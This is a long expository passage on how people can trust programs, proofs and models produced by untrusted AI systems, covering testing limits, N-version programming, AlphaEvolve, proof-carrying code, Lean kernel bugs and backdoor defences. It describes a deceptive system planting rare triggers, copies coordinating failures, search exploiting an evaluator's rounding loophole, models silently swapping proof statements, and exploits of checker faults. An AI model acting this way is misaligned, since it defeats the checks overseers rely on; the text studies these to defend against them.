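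Barstad hoped to get some of this assurance by rewarding short programs, without a human having to read them. His example is a program that calculates the area of a square. A program that is right about every tested square but wrong about some others needs an extra condition, so the shortest program that passes the tests should be right about all squares. This works because the task has a short general rule. Skilled chess judgement may consist largely of exceptions, and a planted exception would then look much like the others. A later section covers methods against such hidden behaviour.

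Sometimes people can close the gap by putting more time or effort into checking. They can test a weather program's forecast by waiting a day. They can also pick a random sample of a program's real uses and check those answers thoroughly. If the program cannot detect which uses will be checked, nobody has to assume that test inputs resemble real ones, because the tests are themselves real uses. This doesn't help when people cannot check the answers even with unlimited effort, or when a single bad answer does its damage before the check is finished.

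### How much a run of clean tests proves

If a program fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, the chance that it passes *n* independent random tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance equals 0.05 when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A program with a higher failure rate would pass all *n* tests less than 5 per cent of the time. After *n* tests without a failure, people can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the program fails on at most about 3/*n* of inputs.

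If a program passes 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Passing 30,000 tests lowers the limit to 1 in 10,000, but a program at that limit would still fail about 100 times in a million uses. Testing can't practically confirm very low failure rates, since a limit of one in a billion takes three billion tests without a failure, or about 95 years at one test per second. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs.

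The limit holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. If the club's program is designed to lose after one opening sequence that occurs in one game in a billion, its failure rate is far below 1 in 10,000, but an opponent who knows the sequence can play it in every game. The limit also assumes that the system did not know the tests, since otherwise its program could store an answer to each one.

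Repeated attempts weaken this guarantee, just as they weaken the guarantee from Freivalds' test. If a system submits 20 programs that each fail on 1 input in 10,000, each program has a 5 per cent chance of passing 30,000 fresh tests, and the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent.

### Comparing independent versions

Barstad's other main safeguard is to obtain several versions of the same program, built on different principles and preferably by different systems, and to treat any disagreement between them as suspicious. Engineers have used a similar method, called N-version programming, since the 1970s. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and a majority vote determines the output.

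The benefit depends on whether the versions fail independently. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures are independent, two or more fail together on about 3 inputs in a million. If a tenth of each version's failures come from a mistake all three share, the majority is wrong on at least 100 inputs in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Twenty-seven students at two American universities, working separately but with the same specification, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million random inputs. Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 output values for an input differed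 from those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, or nearly 1 per cent, and had about a 14 per cent chance of passing its 200 acceptance tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on only about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post about the experiment. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

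About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results after rounding. Programs from different universities shared faults, so a common teacher cannot explain every shared fault. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of misdescribing it. The original paper studied versions of one small program and concluded that several versions may be less reliable together than the theory predicts, not that they are useless.

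In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used the original specification with five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, in 69 combinations. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the acceptance test.

| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main test | 27 | 48 |
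| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program, per million inputs | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Joint failures expected if independent | about 127 | about 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |

Changing the model or the language did not remove the shared mistakes. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs written with different coding tools, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs calculated the circle through all three, which is too large when the points form a long, flat triangle.

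Voting still helped, although it worked well only on rare, isolated faults and badly on common ones. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents, but the averages make it look better than it is, because one very bad program accounts for more than half of the 387. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 10,296 contain at least two programs that never failed, so their majority could not be wrong on any of the inputs. In the other 7,000 groups, at least two of the three programs are faulty, and only 1,548 of these groups had no majority failures.

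Language models also share mistakes outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that models may become less diverse as they improve. A much smaller comparison, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), found that three Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 all gave wrong answers to 6 of 46 difficult science questions, but its test for shared wrong answers was not statistically significant.

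All these studies concern unintentional mistakes, whereas Barstad's argument is about sabotage. He expected a deceptive system to find it harder to make several different implementations fail in the same way. That is plausible if the systems writing the programs have different aims and cannot coordinate. But copies of one model may make the same choices, so each could pick the same trigger, such as a particular date. Their programs would then give the same outputs on every test and fail together on that date. Related models from one company may share enough training to do the same, though nobody has measured how often they would succeed.

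A system that stops whenever the versions disagree is safer than one that follows the majority, because a single sound version is enough to trigger a stop. Knight and Leveson describe two early examples. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much, and Swedish railways turned signals red when two programs gave different results. Both had a safe state to fall back on, which the method requires. It also requires a task with one correct output. Two programs that list legal chess moves should always agree, but two strong chess players often prefer different moves without either necessarily being wrong.

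### Programs that an automatic evaluator selects

Since 2023, researchers have obtained new results by having language models write large numbers of programs and using another program, the evaluator, to select the best. In Google DeepMind's FunSearch, an early success, the model wrote short functions, the evaluator ran and scored them, and the best ones went back into the prompt as examples to improve on.

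One of FunSearch's problems was to find large cap sets, which are collections of points in a grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, with three possible values for each coordinate, the largest known set had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512. The model wrote a function that ranked the points instead of writing out the set itself, and the researchers' code added points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. A bad function could therefore produce a small set but never an invalid one. The functions were short enough to read, and the researchers noticed a symmetry in one of them that helped them improve a related result.

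AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies the same idea to longer programs. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. The system then proposes changes and keeps only the highest-scoring programs that the evaluator accepts as correct. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known solutions to most of them and improved on several.

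In much of the mathematical work, the evolved program searches for a mathematical object, and people rely on the object, which they can check directly, as they would check the factors of a number. They never have to trust the program on an unchecked input. Google's use of AlphaEvolve to schedule work in its data centres is closer to what Barstad proposed, because the evolved program keeps running on new inputs. Google reported that this program recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources on average, and that engineers preferred it to a neural network partly because they could read and debug it.

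The method has spread quickly. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used it to search for grids of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible without forming certain patterns. *CodeEvolve* (2025) is an open-source version that performed competitively on some tasks using a single freely available model. Other successors produce programs that are harder to read. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) added the ability to change several files at once, and *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) has a second AI agent read each program and suggest what geographical knowledge it lacks.

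A search like this also finds flaws in the evaluator. Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians who worked with AlphaEvolve, described a search for a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four other corners. The evaluator accepted distances as equal if they agreed to within a tiny rounding error. AlphaEvolve placed many of the corners at almost the same point, so their distances differed by too little for the evaluator to detect. Tao recommended exact arithmetic as one remedy. AlphaEvolve didn't need a hostile aim to find this loophole, because the search rewards a high score however a program gets it.

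A search can also keep improving its score by chance without making real progress, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians work with AlphaEvolve. Suppose the chess club generates 100 programs that are all exactly as strong as its old engine, and each plays 100 games against that engine with no draws. The best of them will typically win about 62 games and look much stronger than it is. The club would need to test the winner in new games, because the games used to select it are no longer a fair test.

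## Programs and results that come with machine-checked proofs

A proof can rule out a fault on every input, including the rare ones that testing is likely to miss. Such proofs are long and tedious, so people seldom write them, but an untrusted system can write them and a simple program can check them. People then have to make sure that the checker is correct and that the proved statement is what they wanted.

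### Proof-carrying code

This arrangement is about thirty years old. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, wanted an operating system's core to run small programs from untrusted sources. Watching each program as it ran would have been safe but slow. They asked the producer to attach a proof of safety instead, and called the result proof-carrying code. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), presented it as a general method for any computer that receives programs from strangers. It works as follows:

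1. The user publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read the network packet it receives but no other memory.
2. The producer writes a program and compiles it into machine code.
3. A tool called a verification-condition generator goes through the code and writes out a formula that is true only if the code obeys the policy.
4. The producer proves the formula and sends the code and the proof to the user.
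5. The user's computer generates the formula again from the code it received, and a small checker confirms that the proof proves that formula.
6. The program runs at full speed, with no further monitoring.

Suppose a program reads byte 20 of a packet, counting from 0. This is safe only if the packet's length, *L*, is more than 20. If the program tests the length first, the formula to prove is "for every *L*, if *L* > 20, then 20 < *L*", which is trivial. If it skips the test, the formula is "for every *L*, 20 < *L*". This is false for a packet of ten bytes, so no valid proof exists. A dishonest producer could send the unsafe program with the proof for the safe one, but the check would fail because the user's computer derives the formula from the code it received.

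Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, which decide which network packets an application receives. An anonymous summary that shares the title *Proof-Carrying Code* reports that checking a filter took milliseconds, and that the checker was generic, so a new policy did not need a new one. The trusted base contains:

- the safety policy
- the generator, including its description of what each processor instruction does
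- the rules of logic and the proof checker
- the hardware, and the software that loads the program after the check.

The producer, its compiler and whatever found the proof are all outside the trusted base, so the producer can be an untrusted AI system. But the proof covers only the policy. The chess club could receive a program with a valid proof that it never opens a file and always replies within a second, and the program could still be designed to lose.

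### How Lean checks a proof

Lean, which Szeider used to check SAT certificates, is a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking proofs. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. It verifies a proof by checking that the object has the right type, much as an ordinary compiler checks that a program adds numbers to numbers and not to text.

People and AI systems rarely write proof objects directly. They use tactics, which are programs that search for the steps and assemble the object. Tactics can be large and faulty without doing harm, because a much smaller program, the kernel, checks the finished object and rejects it if any step is invalid.

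A Lean file can also contain programs that run while Lean reads it, so anyone who opens an untrusted producer's file in the ordinary way runs the producer's code before the check is complete. When the producer may be dishonest, Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator, which confirms that the proved theorem matches the one the user stated and has the kernel check the proof in isolation from the producer's code.

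Kernels have faults too, and researchers found two in Lean's in July 2026. Either fault let a malicious program obtain a proof of "false", from which every other statement follows. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026), it did not affect comparator. The second fault, which did affect comparator, was in the kernel's handling of certain complicated data types. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof was produced with AI assistance and exploited this second fault. The fix came one hour after the developers received a report of the fault on 28 July, according to a passage from their account reproduced in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

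A second, independently written checker offers some protection. One called nanoda did not have the second fault, but it had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both faults. Lean's notes for version 4.32.2 advise users to update both programs. Independent checkers protect well against accidents, because an innocent mistake is unlikely to trigger two different faults, but they protect less well against a producer that has studied both checkers.

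Faults outside the kernel can also mislead people. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits displayed a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem with Lean's marks of approval beside it. The company found the error while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces it to a function that extracts pieces of text. AI systems helped to find all of these faults. People can use the same ability to repair checkers, but an untrusted producer might not disclose the faults it finds.

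### What a specification leaves out

A correct checker can confirm a proof of the wrong statement. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers but specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has no items out of order. Each further requirement below excludes one bad program, but only the last excludes all of them.

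| The output must be in order and... | A program that qualifies | Its output for 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing more) | always returns an empty list | empty |
| be as long as the input | returns only zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| also use only numbers from the input | repeats the smallest number | 1, 1, 1 |
| contain exactly the input's items, each as often as in the input | sorts the list | 1, 2, 3 |

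For plain numbers, the last specification allows only one output for each input, so the producer has no choice of answer. But if the items are records, such as people sorted by age, ten people of the same age can appear in 3,628,800 different orders, which lets the producer encode almost 22 bits of its choosing. Requiring people of equal age to stay in their original order removes this freedom.

The specification still omits the running time. A program could meet it by trying every possible order until it found the right one. For 20 items there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and at a billion a second the program could take 77 years. Some verification tools prove only that the output is correct if the program stops, so a program that runs for ever would pass.

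The specification also doesn't cover side effects. The program might send a copy of the list to somebody else, delete a file or use all of the computer's memory. Some programming languages make such effects visible. In Lean, for example, a function whose type shows that it just takes a list and returns a list cannot normally open a file. But Lean also lets a programmer tell the compiler to run different code from the code in the proof, so a reader has to check for such instructions. Even a pure function can leak information through the time it takes to run.

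Sorting is among the easiest useful tasks to specify. The chess club could specify exactly what makes a move legal, but it has no formula for a strong move in a crowded position. The club would have to prove that the program plays legally, replies in time and accesses no files, then measure the program's strength in games.

An AI system may also replace the statement with one that is easier to prove. Jones (2026) warned in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* that language models sometimes do this without showing that the two versions are equivalent. People can guard against this by settling the statement before the producer starts and rejecting any change to it. They also have to read every definition the statement uses, since a theorem about "sorted" lists is no use if the producer has redefined the word.

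### Programs that AI systems write and prove

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models can write both a program and a proof that it meets a formal specification. They called this vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding", where a model writes code from an informal request. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in three languages: Dafny, Verus (a tool for the language Rust) and Lean. After a failed attempt, a model saw the error messages and could try again, up to a limit of five attempts for most tasks.

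| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 31% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 18% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The models usually wrote a plausible program but had trouble with the proof. Dafny and Verus use an automatic solver to do much of the proving, while Lean requires a complete proof object for its kernel to check. The models therefore did best in Dafny, whose users must trust more software because it accepts the solver's result without having a small kernel check a proof.

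Bursuc and colleagues also checked for cheating. Their scripts rejected any answer that used a command such as Lean's "sorry", which makes Lean accept a statement without proof, and prevented the models from altering the specifications. They inspected a sample of successful answers by hand and found that about 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak and another 15 per cent had been badly translated from another language. So in nearly a quarter of the sample, the proof was valid but the task was not the one intended. Most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code.

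These scores date from 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. In May 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) still gave 27 per cent as the reported figure for Lean, so it is uncertain how well the newest systems would do on the full collection. More recent results exist for DafnyBench, an easier test in which the system is given a finished program and only has to supply the missing hints that the verifier needs. The best score rose from 68 per cent in 2024 to 89 per cent in 2025. In June 2026, *AxDafny* (2026) reported 92.7 per cent (725 of 782 programs) for a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. But DafnyBench mostly tests local repairs, and *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that it does not fully test the repair of specifications or proofs that span a large body of code.

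As a precaution, *AxDafny* translated the verified programs for a harder set of programming problems into Python and ran them on the problems' original tests. If a program passes the verifier but fails a test, the specification has a gap or the translation has a fault.

A larger example from 2026 is lean-zip, a Lean implementation of the widely used compression library zlib, with proofs that its code is correct. A natural theorem to prove about such a program is that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. This theorem is valuable, but a program that leaves every file unchanged also satisfies it, and the theorem does not cover damaged or malicious archives.

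*who watches the watchers* describes an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on many mutated inputs. The fuzzing exposed two faults, neither in code that the proofs covered. One was in lean-zip's archive reader, which did not check the size an archive listed for its contents, so a crafted file could crash the program. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. A ZIP file of only 156 bytes could list a size so large that the runtime's arithmetic wrapped round to a tiny number. The runtime then allocated 23 bytes and tried to read an enormous amount of data into them, which overwrites other memory.

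The proofs withstood this attack. The faults came from a missing specification and an unverified part of the trusted base, which are where a hostile producer would look first. Recipients of a verified program should therefore still test it, especially on inputs the theorems do not cover.

### Hundreds of theorems at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that most results took an average of around three hours of computation. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with Lean proofs, while Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* puts the share at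 about a third. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs might contain errors.

Errors appeared within a day. Retraction Watch, a news site about withdrawn research, reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a wrong sign. The mistake invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, some to repair a proof and others to correct or clarify a statement.

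A result with a Lean proof can be reliable long before anyone understands it. The release included a Lean-certified proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that fast algorithms can't find even good approximate answers to many optimisation problems. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost no human yet understood any of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, found the manuscript unclear and full of references to earlier work with no explanation of their purpose.

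A valid Lean proof does not guarantee that the written proof beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave a chatbot a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1, with a false proof, and asked it to turn the proof into Lean. The false proof factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, whereas the original expression equals 1. The chatbot used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a valid Lean proof.

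Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in a result OpenAI announced in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The result is that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. At one step, the paper controls a quantity using four extra derivatives of another function (a derivative measures a rate of change), but the corresponding Lean code needs five. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues claim that the Lean code is no evidence that the paper's argument is right, but they do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

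They also prove that no general method can faithfully translate every ambiguous mathematical text. Mathematicians can still compare a particular paper with a particular formal proof.

The mismatch doesn't matter to people who only want to know whether a theorem is true. They can ignore the manuscript and rely on Lean's verdict and a careful reading of the theorem's statement. But people who want ideas to use elsewhere need the written argument, which somebody has to check separately.

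A theorem's statement can be hard to read. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line: no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is more than 2. The Yang–Mills existence problem, which asks whether a theory at the heart of particle physics has a sound mathematical basis, takes many definitions to state. OpenAI announced a proof on 26 October 2026, and a committee of five physicists said it was satisfied on 10 November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that the committee had checked whether the Lean version, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. Its members said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released. This is close to pure capability extraction, because the physicists relied on the kernel and their own reading of the theorem,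 not on the model or its explanation.

AI systems have also begun to formalise mathematics that people had already written. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that a large group of AI agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines. In November Axiom Math announced a formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that fills tens of thousands of pages. Quanta Magazine reports that independent experts were satisfied with both companies' work, and that Axiom says it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process. The quality of such translations still varies a great deal, and an earlier attempt by Meta to formalise 26 textbooks contained many errors.

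### Proofs about systems that act in the world

Some researchers want to extend machine-checked proofs from programs and theorems to entire AI systems. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued for this in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They reasoned that even a superintelligence cannot do what is mathematically impossible, and that people can check proofs they could never have found. They proposed hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a proof that it obeys certain rules. They also hoped to turn what neural networks have learned into ordinary code, which is easier to prove things about (a later section covers this).

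David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out a more general framework with three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct. The certificate may give a limit on the probability of harm instead of an absolute guarantee.

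Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 2 metres a second, takes half a second to react and then slows down by at least 2 metres a second every second. It travels 1 metre before braking and 1 metre while braking, and the whole stop takes 1.5 seconds. A person walking towards it at up to 1.5 metres a second covers 2.25 metres in that time. The robot therefore avoids a collision while moving if it starts to stop whenever a person comes within 4.25 metres. The proof is simple arithmetic, but it assumes that the sensors detect everybody, that nobody runs and that the floor is dry. If a wet floor halves the braking power, the robot needs 6.75 metres and the proof no longer applies.

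Dalrymple has led Safeguarded AI, a programme based on this approach that the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched with a budget of £59 million. Under the original plan, capable AI systems would help experts build world models and specifications, then produce controllers for particular tasks, such as balancing an electricity grid, together with proofs that people could audit. In late 2025, ARIA dropped a plan to fund a dedicated organisation for the machine-learning part because general AI models were improving so quickly at mathematics. It concentrated instead on tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

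In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson disputed the larger claims for formal methods. He accepted that they are useful for software, but argued that a proof is about symbols and applies to the world only as far as the underlying model matches it. The dangers that worry people most involve biology and human society, for which no adequate models exist. Proving that a machine will never make a dangerous molecule, for instance, would require predicting what any molecule does inside a human body. Dickson also argued that proofs about physical systems are not as easy to check as mathematical proofs, because somebody has to confirm by measurement that the real machine and its surroundings match the description, and keep confirming it as they change.

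Supporters reply that a model can be useful without being exact. Engineers could assume the worst floor the warehouse robot is likely to meet and make it stop at 6.75 metres every time, even if it then stops more often than necessary. A world model can likewise allow for a range of behaviour, and a monitor can switch the system to a safe state when events fall outside that range. Designers can also choose systems whose relevant physics is simple, such as a sealed box that erases its contents if anyone opens it.

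This reply is convincing for braking distances, where the worst case can be calculated and stopping is safe. It is much weaker for a system that talks to people. Designers could prove that the system sends only short messages on approved topics, but not that every such message is honest and harmless, because nobody has a formal definition of manipulation or a reliable model of how each reader will respond.

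## Neutralising hidden behaviour without finding it

Tests are likely to miss hidden behaviour with a rare trigger, and proofs can rule it out only where people can write down what the product should do. Close inspection of an AI model can miss it too. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide behaviour in it that no efficient test will detect.

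Some defences work without detecting anything. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare them to handwashing, which removes germs people cannot see and does no harm if there are none. People can likewise apply these defences to every product, whether or not they suspect it.

### Self-correction

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1990), in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems*, showed how to get correct answers on every input from a program that is correct on most of them. Suppose an untrusted system supplies a program *P* that should multiply any whole number from 0 to 999 by 37 and return the last three digits. The producer has planted a wrong answer for 237. A user who needs the answer for 237 picks a random number, say 518, and runs *P* on 237 + 518 = 755 and on 518. The correct outputs are 935 and 166. Their difference,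 769, is the right answer because 37 × 237 = 8,769.

This works because the function is linear. If *f* is the correct function, then *f*(*x* + *r*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*r*), keeping only the last three digits throughout, so *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*). Whatever *x* is, *r* and *x* + *r* are each equally likely to be any of the 1,000 numbers. If *P* is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, each of the two calls has a 1 per cent chance of returning a wrong answer, so an attempt fails at most 2 per cent of the time.

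The user then repeats the procedure with a fresh *r* each time and takes the majority answer. The majority of 11 attempts can be wrong only if at least six fail. The chance of exactly six failures is 462 × 0.02⁶ × 0.98⁵, and more than six is far less likely, so the total is about 3 in 100 million. Choosing which inputs to corrupt doesn't help the producer, because the user never has to rely on *P*'s answer for any particular input.

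Multiplying two unknown numbers takes four calls, because the user has to disguise both. The user splits *x* into random parts *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *y* into *y*₁ + *y*₂, then adds the products *x*₁*y*₁, *x*₁*y*₂, *x*₂*y*₁ and *x*₂*y*₂. If *P* is wrong on at most one input in 16, all four calls are right at least three-quarters of the time, and the user can make an error less likely by repeating the procedure with new random splits and taking the majority answer. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) lists several other functions that can be corrected this way, including the multiplication of polynomials and of some kinds of matrix. Freivalds' test can only reject a wrong matrix product, whereas self-correction supplies the right one.

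The user also needs to know that *P* is right on most inputs. If the user has a trusted source of answers, 300 random tests without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent, by the 3/*n* rule. Without such a source, the user can test whether *P*'s answers are consistent with each other. One test is to pick two random numbers and check that *P*'s answers for them add up to its answer for their sum. A program that multiplied by 38 instead of 37 would always pass this test, so the user also checks that adding 1 to the input adds 37 to the output. Warmbrand explains that a program that passes both tests almost every time must be right on most inputs.

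### When self-correction fails

Self-correction requires a function whose value on one input can be worked out from its values on a few random inputs. Nobody knows how to do this for finding the best move in a chess position, for example.

The method also needs a program that keeps no memory between calls. If *P* has stored 755 when it receives 518, it can subtract to work out that the user's real input is 237, then return a false second answer. If it does this on every attempt, the majority answer will also be wrong. The user can prevent this by starting a fresh copy of *P* for each call and giving it nowhere to store anything. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1989) covered how to check programs that adapt to earlier questions in a separate paper.

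The program's error rate must also be the same in use as in testing. A program that can read the clock could answer correctly for a month and then get every input wrong. As with Freivalds' test, the producer must not be able to predict the random numbers.

Randomly disguising an input can still leave enough information to trigger hidden behaviour. Barstad's calculator, for example, has special circuitry for 237 + 418. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* describes correcting a faulty adding program by adding a random number to one term and subtracting it from the other. With 150 as the random number, 237 + 418 becomes 387 + 268, and the special circuitry is never used. The method works in the paper's example, where the faults are scattered at random. But the disguised numbers still add up to 655, so a producer could defeat the method by corrupting every pair with that total. Only one pair in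 1,000 would then be wrong if the calculator works with three digits.

### Cleaning a learned model

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extended self-correction to models that learn from data. They imagine a tax authority that buys a model to decide which tax returns an auditor should examine. The model is 90 per cent accurate on ordinary returns, but its supplier knows how to get any fraudulent return approved by making a small change, perhaps to how the address is written. The supplier can sell this service to tax evaders.

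The defence uses only the model's outputs. The buyer assumes nothing about how the supplier built the model, and can confirm that it is accurate on average by testing it on fresh random examples. The buyer must assume that the true answers at least approximately follow one of a few simple kinds of pattern, and that inputs are spread evenly over their possible range.

In the simplest case, the true answer is a weighted sum of measurements plus a constant. The subtraction trick no longer works, because the measurements have limits. If a measurement runs from 0 to 10, adding a random amount to it may take it out of range, where there is no reason to trust the model. Even within the range, some points are more likely to come up than others, and the producer could have corrupted the model's answers at those points.

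Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead choose two random points on a straight line through the input of interest. Each point, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the range. The user draws a line through the model's answers at the two points and extends it to the input. Suppose there is one measurement, the true answer is 2*x* + 1, and the user wants the answer at *x* = 4. If the random points are 7 and 9, the model should answer 15 and 19. The answer rises by 2 for each unit, so at 4 it is 15 − 3 × 2 = 9, which is correct. The user repeats this with new points and takes the median result, so that a few corrupted answers have little effect.

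Small errors grow when the user extends the line. If each of the model's answers in the example may be off by 0.1, the result may be off by 0.4. The problem gets worse with more measurements, because nearly all of a high-dimensional region lies close to its edge. A quarter of a ball's volume lies within half its radius of the centre in two dimensions, but less than a thousandth does in ten. Random points therefore tend to be far from the input, and the error grows roughly in proportion to the number of measurements. For 100 measurements, under the basic theorem, a model accurate to within 0.001 on nearly all inputs becomes one accurate to within 2 on every input. The producer can still steer the answer within that margin. If the noise in the real data is benign, an improved method removes any steady bias up or down.

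A similar method works when the true answer involves squares, cubes or higher powers, but the errors can grow enormously. When the answer involves cubes and there are ten measurements, the bound on this growth is on the order of 90³, or 729,000.

The strongest guarantee is for questions whose inputs are lists of yes-or-no facts. If yes is written as +1 and no as −1, the function whose answer is yes only when facts *a* and *b* are both true is −½ + ½*a* + ½*b* + ½*ab*. Any yes-or-no function of such facts can be written this way, as a weighted sum of products of some of the facts. The method requires every nonzero weight to be substantial. This holds for functions that depend on only a few facts, and for decision trees with few levels.

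The buyer queries the suspect model to find which terms matter, discards the model, and estimates the weights from fresh, honest examples. If the model is accurate enough, the list of terms is the same whichever model the supplier chose, so the supplier has no influence on the result. When the smallest weight is ½, as in the example, the model is accurate enough if it is wrong on at most about 1 input in 576.

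The cleaned model can still make mistakes, but it is guaranteed to be almost indistinguishable from one that the buyer could have drawn from a clean source, so the supplier cannot have chosen where those mistakes occur. For some functions, cleaning takes far less computation than any known way of learning from examples alone. If it took as much computation as training a new model, it would be pointless, because the buyer could train one and ignore the supplier.

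No defence of this kind can work for every task. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that if the true answers follow no pattern, questioning the model is no more useful than collecting a similar number of examples. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied a different contest, in which the defender can read the model but the attacker also chooses the function it should compute. They found that when both sides have limited computing power, defence is easier than learning the function from examples, but impossible for kinds of function rich enough to allow obfuscation. Obfuscation means disguising a program so that reading its code reveals nothing useful.

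### Compilers that tamper with programs

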